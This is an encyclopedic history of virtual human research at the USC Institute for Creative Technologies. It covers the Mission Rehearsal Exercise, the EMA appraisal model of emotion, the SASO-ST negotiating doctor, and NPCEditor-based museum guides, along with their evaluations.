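# Virtual humans at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, and the Virtual Human Toolkit

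## The Army institute and the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, 1999 to 2004

A virtual human is a computer character with a body that perceives a person and answers with speech, gesture and facial expression. The Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), a research centre at the University of Southern California (USC), has built them since 1999, largely with money from the United States Army. The first ones played soldiers and villagers in a training simulation. Later ones negotiated with trainees, guided museum visitors and conducted interviews. ICT released much of its software as the Virtual Human Toolkit so that others could build their own characters.

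In *Toward Virtual Humans*, Swartout, Gratch and colleagues define virtual humans as "software artifacts that look like, act like and interact with humans" inside a virtual environment. For training, they wanted characters that could act in a three-dimensional scene, converse face to face and show emotion. Earlier research had produced characters that moved about and handled objects but could not converse, and others that conversed well but could not take part in a physical task. In its first large project, ICT tried to combine all these abilities in one character.

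### Why the Army paid for an institute

By the late 1990s, some commercial video games had become more engaging than the military's simulators. Swartout (2024), in *50 Years in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the Department of Defense asked what it could gain from closer ties with the entertainment industry, and that a National Research Council workshop in 1996 endorsed the idea. Lindheim (2024), in *When Hollywood Met the Department of Defense*, describes how Richard Lindheim, then a television executive at Paramount, attended a workshop where Anita Jones, the department's head of research, wanted to know whether commercial games could teach soldiers to fly or drive. Lindheim suggested interactive stories that would teach officers to make decisions. After a pilot project for a military college, the Army's chief scientist, Mike Andrews, proposed a permanent institute. The Army wanted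 it inside a university, as neutral ground for soldiers and film people.

Military training also had a gap. Peacekeeping brought young officers into close contact with civilians, crowds and reporters, but most military simulators reproduced vehicles. The alternative was a mock village with hired actors, which Swartout, Hill and colleagues describe in *Toward the Holodeck* as expensive and hard to adapt to a new crisis.

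USC and the Army marked the signing of the contract on 18 August 1999. Nextgov's *Army turns to Hollywood for realism* (2000) put its value at $45 million over five years, and Swartout remembers it as the largest contract USC had received. The Army followed it in 2004 with $100 million for another five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record Research Grant for USC*. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies (2024) announced a further five-year contract worth $181.3 million. Bathurst (2026), in *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans*, still describes ICT as an Army University Affiliated Research Center, the formal name for this kind of sponsored university laboratory.

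Lindheim became ICT's first executive director and William Swartout its director of technology. Swartout, Randall Hill and Jonathan Gratch came from USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), an older computing laboratory. David Traum joined to head the natural language group. Stacy Marsella and Jeff Rickel worked on the project from ISI, and in April 2001 USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, named Rickel as project leader. Rickel designed much of the virtual human architecture before he died in July 2003, while the work was still under way.

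The starting point was Steve, a teaching agent that Rickel and W. Lewis Johnson had built at ISI. Navy recruits saw Steve through a virtual reality headset as a legless floating figure that instructed them and answered simple questions. Its reasoning was general, and its knowledge of each job was kept in a separate description of the steps, their order and their purpose, so a developer could move Steve to a new job by writing a new description. But Steve had no emotions, and its conversation was limited.

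### A road accident in Bosnia

The new project was the Mission Rehearsal Exercise (MRE). The trainee plays a lieutenant whose platoon is on its way to help another unit, which an angry crowd is threatening during a weapons inspection. At the meeting point in a small Bosnian town, the lieutenant finds that one of the platoon's vehicles has collided with a civilian car. A boy lies badly hurt in the road beside his frantic mother, a crowd is gathering, and a television crew starts filming. The lieutenant can carry on and leave the boy, stay and leave the other unit without help, or split the platoon. Television writer Larry Tuch wrote the scenario, in which nobody uses a weapon.

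A session has one of four endings, depending on what the trainee does. The sergeant explains what happened, gives advice and carries out orders. Instead of choosing from a menu, the trainee can say anything to the sergeant, the medic or the mother, within the limits of what the software can understand.

ICT first showed MRE at its official opening, which Swartout dates to 26 September 2000. Visitors faced a curved screen over 31 feet wide and nearly 9 feet high, with loudspeakers placed so that a helicopter seemed to pass overhead. The system had first run from start to finish only the Saturday before. It crashed once in dozens of demonstrations.

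At that point the characters relied on an operator who listened to the trainee and told the software what the trainee had said, because the team had not finished the language understanding. The speech recogniser recognised only key words and phrases, and the team had not yet connected it to the theatre. Minor characters followed scripts, while the sergeant, the medic and the mother ran on reasoning software built on Steve. Only the mother had a model of emotion, which Gratch and Marsella designed so that her reactions depended on what events meant for her goals.

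Several hundred people saw this prototype, and some officers called it "almost too real". The team was surprised at how strongly it moved people who had been in similar situations. These reactions are anecdotes from a demonstration and don't measure training value. The Nation's *The Army's Dream Lab*, a critical report from about 2001, complained that Hollywood writers and game designers had produced the scenarios without linguists, historians or political scientists. Its reporter noted that the grieving mother never spoke up, and that if she had, it would not have been in English. The team did take advice from a retired brigadier general, which addresses military procedure but not the objection about language and culture.

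### From the trainee's words to the sergeant's reply

Over the next three years the team replaced the operator with working software. Swartout, Gratch and colleagues, in *Simulation Meets Hollywood*, set out the stages between a trainee's remark and a character's answer:

1. A speech recogniser converts the sound into its single best guess at the words. It also signals when the trainee starts and stops talking, and the characters' gaze and turn-taking depend on that signal.
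2. A semantic parser converts the words into a structured description: whom the trainee is addressing, whether the sentence is a statement, question or command, and which actions or conditions it mentions. Fixed patterns handle expected sentences accurately. A statistical component produces a partial result when the input is garbled.
3. Each character's dialogue manager compares this description with the current situation and fills in missing pieces where it can. It then classifies the remark as one or more dialogue acts, such as a request, an assertion or an acknowledgement. These acts update the information state, a record of obligations, commitments, topics and whose turn it is to speak.
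4. The character selects its next action. An unanswered question in the information state is a reason to speak, but speaking competes with listening and with physical tasks, for which a planner keeps working out what remains to be done.
5. A language generator selects the content of the reply, plans the sentence and chooses the wording.
6. A scheduler matches gestures and lip movements to the words, and a speech synthesiser produces the voice.

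The dialogue manager, planner, emotion model and language generator ran in Soar, a general architecture for building intelligent agents. A Soar program consists of if-then rules that read from and write to a single working memory. Many rules can propose a next step at the same time, and Soar selects one. The team was already familiar with this approach. *Three Decades of Thinking with Machines* (Hill, 2025) describes earlier work with Soar on training spacecraft-communication operators.

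The shared memory, often called a blackboard, was a practical choice because nobody could list in advance what one module would need from another. A different group was developing each component, and each group was attempting something new. With fixed connections, the programmers would have had to rewire the system every time they discovered a new dependency. The blackboard let every component read the others' intermediate results from the start. Speech recognition, parsing, gesture scheduling and speech synthesis stayed outside Soar. Each relied on existing software that would have been difficult to rewrite, and each had well-defined inputs and outputs, so it would have benefited less from the blackboard.

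The sharing took place only within each character, since the characters exchanged messages with one another over a separate communication link. The team also restricted what a character could perceive, because players become frustrated with characters that see through walls. *Virtual Humans in the Mission Rehearsal Exercise System*, by Hill, Gratch and colleagues, describes limiting vision to 190 degrees horizontally and 90 vertically, and letting a loud noise such as a helicopter drown out speech.

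### "Secure the area"

The characters understood their work through the task model, an explicit description of possible actions, their preconditions and effects, and who is responsible for them or may authorise them. For example, a helicopter pilot must identify the landing zone before landing, and marking it with smoke makes that possible. The model stores this dependency as a causal link, so if someone puts out the smoke too early, the planner can recognise a threat to the landing.

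Steve's task descriptions already recorded who was responsible for each step. For MRE the team added who had authority over it, because in an army the person who does a job often needs an order to begin it. For example, "Secure the area" is one step in helping the boy. The lieutenant has authority over this step, and the sergeant is responsible for it. It divides into four smaller steps, and for each one a squad leader is responsible and the sergeant has authority.

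When the trainee says "secure the area", the sergeant's dialogue manager finds the matching step in the task model. It records that the lieutenant is committed to the step, that the order places an obligation on the sergeant, and that the step is authorised. The sergeant's plan already includes securing the area as a sensible next move, so the sergeant answers "yes sir". This answer commits the sergeant to the step, which becomes the sergeant's current focus.

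Because the sergeant cannot complete a team task alone, the software creates two new goals, to open a conversation with the squad leaders and to announce the task to them. The sergeant calls for their attention, asks for security on all sides, and assigns the first squad the sector from 12 to 4 and the second the sector from 4 to 8. Each assignment authorises one of the smaller steps and commits the sergeant to it, as the lieutenant's order did one level higher. When the squads move, the sergeant's software infers that they have understood. Once the area is secure, the conversation closes.

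The characters apply the same rules to any order that matches a step in the model, rather than following a script stored for one sentence, and they can reject or question an order that conflicts with their plans. They are limited by the number of steps and sentences that the developers supplied. In the version that Swartout and colleagues describe, the sergeant's recogniser had a vocabulary of a few hundred words and a grammar covering 16,000 distinct utterances. The sergeant's task knowledge covered about 40 tasks and 150 properties of the world. A character typically replied within 3 seconds and looked away from the trainee while preparing the answer, as people do.

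Such a small vocabulary could work because the story narrowed what people were likely to say. Robinson, Martinovski and colleagues found some support for this in *Issues in corpus development for multi-party multi-modal task-oriented dialogue*. Across about 30 tests, 22 human speakers used only 466 different words in total, and the latest sessions added almost no new ones. The result comes from one short scenario with a fixed role for the trainee, so it is weak evidence about open conversation.

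### The tests with cadets

Early test users without military knowledge often failed because they did not know what a lieutenant should do, so the team turned to military cadets. Traum, Robinson and Stephan, in *Evaluation of multi-party virtual reality dialogue interaction* (2004), compared three dialogues from March 2003 with three from December 2003. Between those dates, the team had replaced the recogniser's fixed grammar with a statistical model trained on earlier sessions, and had let the sergeant, who previously only responded, take the initiative.

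The evaluators counted how many tasks each trainee attempted and how many succeeded. They scored recognition with F-scores, which combine how much the software found with how much of that was correct; a perfect score is 1. They also coded every utterance for appropriateness and added up points: 2 for an appropriate response by a character, 3 for an appropriate new initiative, minus 1 for an inappropriate utterance, and minus 2 for wrongly leaving a trainee's remark unanswered. Four coders agreed closely.

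| Dialogue | Tasks attempted | Tasks resolved | Tasks outside the model | Speech recognition | Semantic parsing | Appropriateness total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 1 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.50 | −25 |
| March, 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.48 | −8.5 |
| March, 3 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −18 |
| December, 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 16 |
| December, 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 83 |
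| December, 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 93.5 |

In total, trainees completed 7 of 35 attempted tasks in March and 13 of 29 in December. Excluding tasks that the characters had no model of, trainees completed 7 of 21 and 13 of 20. Speech recognition scores roughly doubled, while semantic parsing scores hardly improved on average.

The trend is encouraging, but six dialogues are very few, and the first December trainee succeeded no more often than those in March. The appropriateness score also favours the later system because its highest mark is for initiatives, which the March dialogue model did not provide for. A sample exchange shows some of the remaining problems. When the lieutenant asked what to do, the sergeant replied that this was not the sergeant's responsibility, although advising the lieutenant is part of the job. Later the sergeant rejected an order to send the second squad without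 giving a reason, and only afterwards proposed sending the fourth.

This evaluation measured dialogue quality but not learning. Traum and colleagues wrote that the system's real value lay in how well it trained people, and listed learning among the evaluations they still planned to do. They described MRE as moving from a demonstration to something its intended users could train with.

### What integration produced and what it cost

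Swartout and colleagues' main scientific claim was that integrating the parts had raised new research questions and suggested answers to old ones. Researchers usually treat integration as a chore that follows the main research.

The lieutenant's first question, "What happened here?", shows how the emotion model helped the sergeant interpret speech. A common rule for interpreting a speaker selects the most recent event, so the sergeant would reply that the lieutenant had just driven up. But the emotion model had recorded the accident as the upsetting event, and the dialogue software could read that record in the shared memory, so the sergeant described the accident. The emotion model also influenced wording. The language generator represented the sergeant's attitudes and the emotional tone of each possible phrase as points in a mathematical space, and gave higher scores to phrases closer to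 those attitudes. A sergeant who blamed the mother could say "they rammed into us". A second score rewarded sentences that kept the intended content, since the most flattering phrasing may leave out who hit whom.

With several characters in one scene, the software had to work out whom the trainee was addressing, a problem most dialogue research of the time had been able to ignore. The team adopted a convention in which a name or rank opens a conversation, which then continues until its purpose is met or someone closes it. The team's worked examples make its claim about the emotion model plausible, but it did not report an experiment comparing the sergeant with and without the model.

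Bugs that arose between modules were hard to trace because separate groups had written the modules involved. Small differences in timing could make the characters behave differently on two runs with identical input, so programmers sometimes could not reproduce a fault. In the first prototype, the team handled software versions casually, which produced apparent errors that took a long time to track down. The team later adopted version control, tested the whole system about every two weeks, and wrote simple stand-ins for missing parts, including a fake speech recogniser that accepted typed text.

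The team reused about 80 per cent of the general-purpose virtual human code from MRE in a system on a second subject, in which an Army captain must persuade a doctor to relocate a clinic. This reuse helped the team build an initial version in about 90 days.

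## Negotiating characters and a computer model of emotion, 2002 to 2010

ICT carried software over from MRE to the clinic negotiation, including a model of emotion that Gratch and Marsella named EMA (Emotion and Adaptation). In *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing*, Gratch (2025) recalls that a mentor, Paul Rosenbloom, first suggested adding emotion to Soar, and that the idea took shape in MRE. Characters in a training exercise have to react sensibly to whatever the trainee decides, so the software must work out their emotions as the scene unfolds, whereas a film-maker can script them in advance. In the later system, the model also helps determine how a character negotiates.

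### From an event to an emotion

EMA follows appraisal theory, a psychological theory in which emotions arise from appraisal, a person's judgment of what an event implies for their goals. The person then copes with the emotion by changing the world or by changing their own beliefs or attention. In an example from Swartout and colleagues, a character feels distress at an event, copes by shifting the blame to somebody else, and then appraises the event again and feels anger.

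To automate this, Gratch and Marsella needed something for the appraisal rules to examine, and they used the character's plans. The task model already recorded which actions cause or prevent which results. EMA's version also gives each fact a utility (how much the character wants or dislikes it) and a probability, and it records who intends what. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, explain how the software reads its appraisal variables from this record. The accident in Bosnia can serve as an illustration, seen from the sergeant's side:

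| Appraisal variable | How the software determines it | The boy's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Checks whether a fact has utility itself, or helps or blocks something that has | Undesirable |
| Likelihood | Assigns 1 or 0 to past and present facts, and takes the plan's probability for future ones | Certain, though the boy's death is only possible |
| Blame or credit | Finds who performed the action that caused the fact, and can consider intention, foresight and coercion | The driver of either vehicle |
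| Controllability | Looks for an action of the character's own that would change the outcome | Higher if the sergeant can call a helicopter |
| Changeability | Looks for someone else's action that would change the outcome | Higher if the medic can treat the boy |

Each pattern of values has an emotion label. An undesirable fact produces sadness if it is certain and fear if it is not. A desirable fact produces joy if it is certain and hope if it is not. Anything that no known action could have caused also produces surprise. Guilt requires harm to someone else for which the character is to blame. Anger requires an undesirable fact, another person to blame, and at least some control over the outcome.

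The strength of an emotion in EMA depends on both utility and probability. For hope, EMA multiplies the two, so a 30 per cent chance of reaching a goal worth 100 points gives a hope of 30 (Gratch, Marsella and colleagues, 2009, *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*). Many emotions can be active at once. The software adds up those of each type to form a mood, which strengthens new emotions of that type. The strongest of the emotions involved in the character's latest thinking determines its facial expression and its next attempt at coping.

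Coping works in the opposite direction from appraisal. The software finds the entries in the record that produced the emotion and tries to change them. If control is high, it favors planning, acting or seeking information, so a sergeant who can summon a helicopter will intend to do so. If control is low, it favors changing what the character believes or wants. The sergeant might come to believe that the boy is less likely to die, which Marsella and Gratch call wishful thinking, or care less about the outcome, which they call distancing.

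The sergeant might also shift responsibility to the mother, as long as she played some causal part in the accident. The boy's condition doesn't change, but the record now contains another person to blame, so the next appraisal can label the event with anger. Anger is harder to reach under the 2009 rules than the original example suggests, because the software gives priority to shifting blame when control is low, and anger requires that control not be low.

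Other parts of the character use these results. The sergeant's rule for interpreting "What happened here?" is based on Swartout and colleagues' observation that people often attend most to whatever upsets them. The sergeant would misunderstand the question if the lieutenant meant something less upsetting. The animation software links some expressions to appraisal, so that they reveal the character's underlying state, and others to coping, so that the character can display an emotion deliberately.

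### Comparing EMA with people

Researchers then usually tested emotional characters by asking viewers whether they seemed believable, a word with no agreed definition. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, presented at a conference in July 2004, Gratch and Marsella instead examined whether EMA's appraisals and coping changed over time as people's do. A journal version, *Evaluating a computational model of emotion*, appeared in 2005 in a special issue for the best papers.

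For comparison they used the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, a clinical instrument in which people imagine a stressful episode in three stages. At each stage, respondents report what they would feel, how they see the situation and what they would do. In one episode, someone urgently needs a document that proves their qualifications, still has not found it after several days, and finally has to manage without it. The questionnaire's developers had established how healthy adults' answers typically change from stage to stage.

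Gratch and Marsella translated the questionnaire's episodes into small plans for EMA instead of giving it the text. There were two kinds of plan, each with a good and a bad ending. In the "aversive" plans, something bad has happened that the character may be able to reverse: a friend has left, and joining a club could restore the lost companionship. Companionship had a utility of 100, and the chance that the club would help was 66 per cent in the first stage, 33 in the second, and either 100 or 0 in the third. In the "loss" plans, something bad is approaching, and its probability was 50 per cent, then 75, then either 100 or 0.

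EMA reproduced seven of the nine expected trends fully and two partly. As control declined, for example, the simulated character moved from acting on the problem to avoiding information about it and caring less about the goal. Sadness did not fit, because people should feel sadder when a loss is approaching than when they might still reverse the damage, and EMA produced the opposite. Its rules turned a loss that was still uncertain into fear. EMA also gave the character no control over the approaching loss at any stage, whereas people's sense of control starts higher and then declines. Gratch and Marsella traced the lack of control to the plan they had written, which contained no action the character could take. The evaluation led them to revise the emotion rules, and they added the requirement of some control for anger in that revision.

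Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gratch and Marsella wrote the plans and chose the probabilities themselves, and the trends are averages that may not describe any individual. The software also proposed ways of coping without carrying them out, so the test did not cover the full cycle, in which shifting the blame turns distress into anger.

The 2009 article addresses a dispute over why some emotional reactions take a fraction of a second and others follow long reflection. Several psychologists explain the difference by assuming more than one kind of appraisal. Klaus Scherer's theory has three levels of processing and a fixed order of checks, beginning with whether the event is relevant. Smith and Kirby's theory combines a fast process that relies on memory with a slower one that relies on reasoning. Marsella and Gratch argue that a single appraisal process that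 is always fast is enough. They attribute the delays to perception and reasoning, which keep changing the record that appraisal examines.

They illustrate this with an accident in their laboratory. While they were filming actors for a study of gestures, a pigeon flew in through the window. In 2.6 seconds one actor went from apparent surprise to fear, raised an umbrella as if to strike, and then moved to help the bird. In EMA's simulation, an unexpected sound surprises the character, who turns towards it. After 200 milliseconds the character sees the bird approaching and infers an attack. Injury is undesirable, still uncertain and seems hard to prevent, so the model labels the emotion as fear and the character backs away. The extra distance gives the character room to swing the umbrella and so more control over the situation, and the fear becomes anger.

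The simulation departs from the video when the bird gets caught in another actor's hair. EMA produces anger about the bird's injury, while the real actor appeared to feel sympathy. Marsella and Gratch conclude that the model needs more emotions felt on behalf of others. The example shows that one fast process can generate this sequence, but it can't settle the dispute, because the rival theories can explain the video too, as Marsella and Gratch show. They also set the simulated delays by hand, some from the recording itself, and wrote a special rule to infer that the bird would attack.

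Gratch and colleagues had more control in an experiment with the board game Battleship. They recruited 107 people to play for money against an opponent who was secretly working with the researchers. The opponent watched each player's board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses, so the researchers could decide who won. Players answered questions at the start, when one side had lost three of its four ships, and at the end. On average, they put their chance of winning at 55 per cent at the start. By the middle of the game, losing players put it at 27 per cent and winning players at 76 per cent.

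EMA's coping rules implied that losing players would value victory less, try less hard and overestimate their chances. Losing players did come to value victory less, and they reported trying less hard, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. They did not show the expected wishful thinking. Those who had most wanted to win were, if anything, more pessimistic than the other losing players. Among winning players, those who had most wanted to win were more optimistic, with a correlation of 0.46. Players who had cared little at first also became keener once they were ahead, which EMA had no rule to predict.

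In his 2025 essay, Gratch writes that agents with emotional mechanisms behaved more adaptively than agents that only deliberated. The questionnaire, the video and the board game do not test that claim, because they compare EMA with people rather than with a character without EMA.

### A doctor who does not take orders

SASO-ST, the first of the Stability and Support Operations systems, used EMA in a negotiation. In *Virtual Humans for non-team interaction training*, Traum, Swartout and colleagues describe a scenario in which the trainee plays an Army captain who must persuade Doctor Perez to move a clinic that a planned military operation could damage. Ideally the captain does this without threats or force, and without revealing the operation.

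The team reused most of MRE's general code, but the old dialogue model assumed that everyone was on the same side. MRE's soldiers shared their main goals, had fixed roles and trusted one another's honesty and competence. Doctor Perez is neutral at first and wants to stay with the patients. In this software, only a superior's order obliges a character to act. The captain has no authority over the doctor, so a request obliges the doctor only to respond. When the captain says that the clinic is unsafe, the software records the captain's commitment to this claim, but the doctor may still disbelieve it.

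The team added a trust score to decide whether the doctor adopts such a claim as a belief. The score is a weighted sum of three measures:

- Solidarity counts how often the captain's statements and demands agree with the doctor's goals.
- Credibility counts how often the captain's statements agree with what the doctor already believes.
- Familiarity reflects how far the captain follows the norms of politeness.

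This way of counting credibility has an awkward consequence: a true warning makes the captain less credible if it contradicts what the doctor believes.

To find out how people would play the doctor, the team held role-plays between two people, each with their own background information and goals. One "doctor" kept the conversation on the military's part in the coming battle for more than ten turns. Another disputed the danger and refused to leave the patients, and a third offered to move in exchange for medical supplies. These attitudes match three that researchers had already described in human negotiation. Traum, Swartout and colleagues, in *A Virtual Human Dialogue Model for Non-Team Interaction*, turned them into strategies with explicit conditions:

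| Strategy | When the doctor adopts it | When the doctor drops it | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The negotiation seems undesirable but escapable | It begins to seem useful, or inescapable | Changes the subject and leaves the proposal unanswered |
| Attack | The negotiation seems undesirable and inescapable | It becomes desirable, or avoiding or defending would pay better | Points out flaws in the plan or criticises the captain |
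| Negotiate | Talking promises a better result than not talking | The expected benefit falls too low, or the talks are complete | Solves problems and bargains |

The conditions come directly from EMA. The software appraises the negotiation as an event, based on whether it is desirable and whether the doctor can avoid it, and the strategy is a way of coping with that appraisal. The strategy also affects the doctor's posture, which is closed when the doctor is distrustful and relaxes as trust grows.

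For the avoidance strategy, the team had to change the rules of conversation. MRE's characters took the initiative when the talk drifted off topic, so the team switched this rule off for a doctor who is trying to make it drift. They also added a dialogue act for evading a question, because an outright refusal would commit the doctor to a position and might offend the captain. For the attack strategy, the software searches the task model for problems with the move, such as unmet preconditions, harmful side effects or a better alternative, and adds each one to the doctor's list of things to say.

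### One negotiation, step by step

Traum and colleagues published two sample conversations with notes on what changed inside the doctor's software. In the more successful one, the captain greets the doctor courteously, and familiarity rises. The captain then confirms having orders to help move the clinic. The doctor does not want this, so solidarity falls and the doctor starts to avoid the subject, complaining about the war and the lack of supplies.

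The captain says that the clinic is unsafe and that the Army can't protect it. This contradicts the doctor's beliefs and lowers the captain's credibility. But the doctor's task model also includes an attack by the captain's side, which would make the statement true, so the doctor asks whether the captain is going to attack. The captain declines to say more, and later says that the Army is trying to help these people too. Solidarity rises and the doctor's control over the situation falls. The doctor can no longer escape the discussion and switches to a strategy of attack, objecting that many patients are in critical condition.

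The captain now answers the objections one at a time, offering transport, local helpers and supplies at the new site. Each offer raises solidarity, until the doctor becomes willing to negotiate. The doctor asks for antibiotics and plasma before any move, and the captain agrees.

In the other conversation, the captain skips the courtesies and answers "Yes" when the doctor asks about an attack. That answer reveals the operation and lowers solidarity again. The captain then insists that the move is urgent but offers nothing, and the doctor refuses and ends the meeting.

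After a session, the trainee can read an annotated transcript of this kind, which shows how each remark affected the doctor's trust, beliefs and strategy. Traum and colleagues consider this an advantage over practising with a person, who usually doesn't reveal their reasons and may resent being asked about them.

### How well the doctor understood people

By the time Traum and colleagues described the dialogue model, more than 50 people had played the captain, most of them more than once. They could usually hold a coherent conversation but had problems when they raised ideas outside the doctor's vocabulary. Most did not persuade the doctor in their first session, but they generally succeeded in the next after a brief explanation of good technique, such as building trust before arguing.

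The team had not yet fully analysed these sessions. The improvement has at least two possible explanations. People may have learned to negotiate, or they may have learned what this doctor rewards, since the advice they received, to build trust first, matches the scoring rules fairly closely. The account mentions no comparison group that made a second attempt without the advice, and no test of how the same people negotiated with a human being.

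*Dealing with Doctors* (Traum, Swartout and colleagues, 2005) reports good results from Wizard of Oz tests, in which a hidden person controls a character that appears to act by itself. In these tests, the doctor character had enough task knowledge and possible replies for a productive conversation. The tests could not measure how well the software understood speech, and the team was still evaluating the automated version.

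The team also collected conversations for this purpose. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *SASO-ST* reports over 190 dialogues with 72 users. Most transcripts include a log of the speech recogniser's output and how later stages interpreted it, so a researcher can find where an error arose. The team labelled most utterances with their meaning and used the labels to train and evaluate the language understanding software.

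A sample from the collection contains several lapses. The doctor once admits to not understanding. Later, when the captain promises trucks, the doctor replies that the new site has no supplies, although the captain has already offered supplies. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether such a reply is a misunderstanding or a tactic. Traum and colleagues saw this as a strength of the scenario, because a doctor who is avoiding or attacking can plausibly ignore a remark. Some failures of understanding therefore do not harm the conversation. For the same reason, a smooth conversation is poor evidence that the doctor understood the captain.

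## Museum guides, listeners and interviewers, 2006 to 2017

ICT first showed Sergeant Blackwell, a life-size soldier on a transparent screen, at the Army Science Conference in 2004. After each question, a program selected one of Blackwell's 83 spoken lines. It had no task model, trust score or negotiating strategy, all of which the software for Doctor Perez had to consult before he could answer the captain. Over the following years, ICT used Blackwell's design for museum guides, simulated patients and a character that answers questions about Army careers. It used a related design for an interviewer that asks people about their mental health.

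The design suits conversations in which the person asks and the character replies. A scriptwriter decides everything the character can say, and a basic version needs only a speech recogniser, the selection program and software that plays the animated replies. Such a character can't do most of what the sergeant in MRE could do. Blackwell can't carry out an order, follow a plan or compose a sentence for a situation the writer did not foresee.

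### How NPCEditor chooses an answer

The selection program is called NPCEditor, after the "non-player characters" of video games. A designer enters the character's answers and some sample questions, links each question to the answers that suit it, and presses a button to train the program. Leuski and Traum (2011), in *NPCEditor*, treat matching questions to answers as a kind of translation. Words such as "where" and "why" are common in questions and rare in answers, so a good answer may share no words with its question. The program therefore handles questions and answers as two languages and uses the linked pairs as examples of how one translates into the other.

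It first estimates how probable each word w is in each stored text s:

p(w | s) = λ × (count of w in s ÷ length of s) + (1 − λ) × (count of w in all texts ÷ length of all texts)

The second term gives a small probability to words that do not occur in s, which would otherwise have a probability of zero. The program tunes λ, a number between 0 and 1, on the training data. It does this calculation separately for questions and answers.

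When a visitor asks a new question Q, made up of the words q₁ to qₘ, the program estimates how likely each answer word a is to occur in a suitable reply:

P(a | Q) = Σₛ [p(a | Aₛ) × p(q₁ | Qₛ) × … × p(qₘ | Qₛ)] ÷ Σₛ [p(q₁ | Qₛ) × … × p(qₘ | Qₛ)]

Here Qₛ and Aₛ are a linked question and answer, and the sums run over all such pairs. The product of the question-word probabilities measures how well the new question fits a sample question. The result is a weighted average of the answers' word probabilities, with more weight on answers whose sample questions fit better.

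Finally, the program compares this estimate with every stored answer A, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(A) = Σₐ P(a | Q) × log [P(a | Q) ÷ p(a | A)]

The best answer has the lowest D. In an example with invented numbers, a character has only two linked pairs, one about its birthplace and one about its training, and the only answer words are "Ohio" and "desert". A visitor asks "Where born?"

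| Invented values | Birthplace pair | Training pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "where" in the sample question | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "born" in the sample question | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Weight (share of the total) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "Ohio" in the answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "desert" in the answer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Divergence D, with natural logarithms | 0.03 | 1.44 |

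The estimate for "Ohio" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for "desert". The birthplace answer is much closer to this mixture, so the character gives that answer.

An answer must also pass a threshold, which the program sets from the training data. If several answers pass, the character gives the one it has used least recently, so a visitor who gets a wrong reply and repeats the question may get a right one, as if the character had misheard. If no answer passes, the character gives an off-topic line such as "I am not authorized to comment on that", and after several of these it suggests a question to ask.

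Leuski and Traum tested the method on Blackwell's 1,261 sample questions by repeatedly training on nine tenths of them and testing on the rest. NPCEditor ranked a linked answer first for 62 per cent of the questions. Matching new questions to old ones achieved 58 per cent, and a support vector machine, a standard text classifier, achieved 53 per cent. In *Building Effective Question Answering Characters*, Leuski, Patel and colleagues report results for seven characters with less material, where NPCEditor averaged 53 per cent and the support vector machine 48 per cent. The support vector machine did slightly better than NPCEditor on the smallest of these characters, which had 39 questions.

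### When the recogniser mishears

A misheard word changes the estimate, so Leuski and colleagues measured how much harm speech recognition errors did. They recruited 20 people from their own organisation who did not work on the project. Each person asked Blackwell ten questions from the training data, as well as five they had written themselves and five they made up on the spot. The recogniser suited the voices of three male demonstrators and made many mistakes with other people. The average word error rate, which compares the number of wrong, missing and extra words with the number spoken, was 37 per cent.

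The researchers then transcribed by hand what each person had said and ran these transcripts through NPCEditor. Three raters scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 6 (fluent and fitting). Answers to the hand-typed transcripts averaged 4.83 and answers to the recogniser's output averaged 4.56, a small but statistically significant difference.

For the ten supplied questions, transcription errors made no noticeable difference until the error rate passed 60 per cent. For people's own questions, the answers got worse as the error rate rose, even when the transcripts were corrected. Unfamiliar words caused trouble for both programs, because both had learned from the same data. In a later article, Leuski and Traum give the 60 per cent limit without distinguishing the two kinds of question. That limit may be too high even for the supplied questions, because the researchers averaged all answers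 up to a given error rate, and the many questions with few or no errors can hide bad answers near the limit.

In one conversation the speech recogniser turned a question about virtual friends into "The universal friends", and Blackwell claimed not to have heard. A soldier can believably mishear or decline to comment, so these replies hide the system's failures, much as the doctor's evasions did.

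The basic program considers each question by itself, so questions that depend on the previous exchange caused a notable share of the wrong answers. For *Gunslinger*, an experience set in a Wild West saloon, designers partly worked around this by training a separate classifier for each stage of the story. They also added the direction of the visitor's gaze to the question as an extra word, so that "What is your name?" could get a different answer depending on which character the visitor was looking at.

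Writing the characters' material could be quick or very laborious. At a 2008 workshop, about 30 people, mostly graduate students, built six characters with 30 to 40 responses each for a game of "Clue" in two afternoons. Army developers, by contrast, wrote characters with 2,000 answers and more than 20,000 questions. Leuski and Traum acknowledge that keeping a collection that large consistent becomes tedious.

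### Museum guides and recorded witnesses

Blackwell spent December 2006 to July 2007 at the Cooper-Hewitt Museum in New York and later went to two other museums. Leuski and Traum report that more than 100,000 visitors spoke with the character. Boston's Museum of Science then received two guides, the twins Ada and Grace, whom ICT named after the computing pioneers Ada Lovelace and Grace Hopper. They had about 400 answers, aimed mainly at children aged 7 to 14, about computers, robots, communications, the exhibits and themselves. Leuski and Traum date the exhibit's opening to the autumn of 2008, but ICT's profile of Swartout, *The Long Game* (2026), dates the twins to 2010.

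According to the profile, over 250,000 visitors met Ada and Grace. Many probably only listened, because a museum volunteer usually asked the questions. Swartout recalls parents who looked at their phones at first and then put them away to join in. This suggests the twins could hold a family's attention, but neither his recollection nor the visitor count shows what the children learned.

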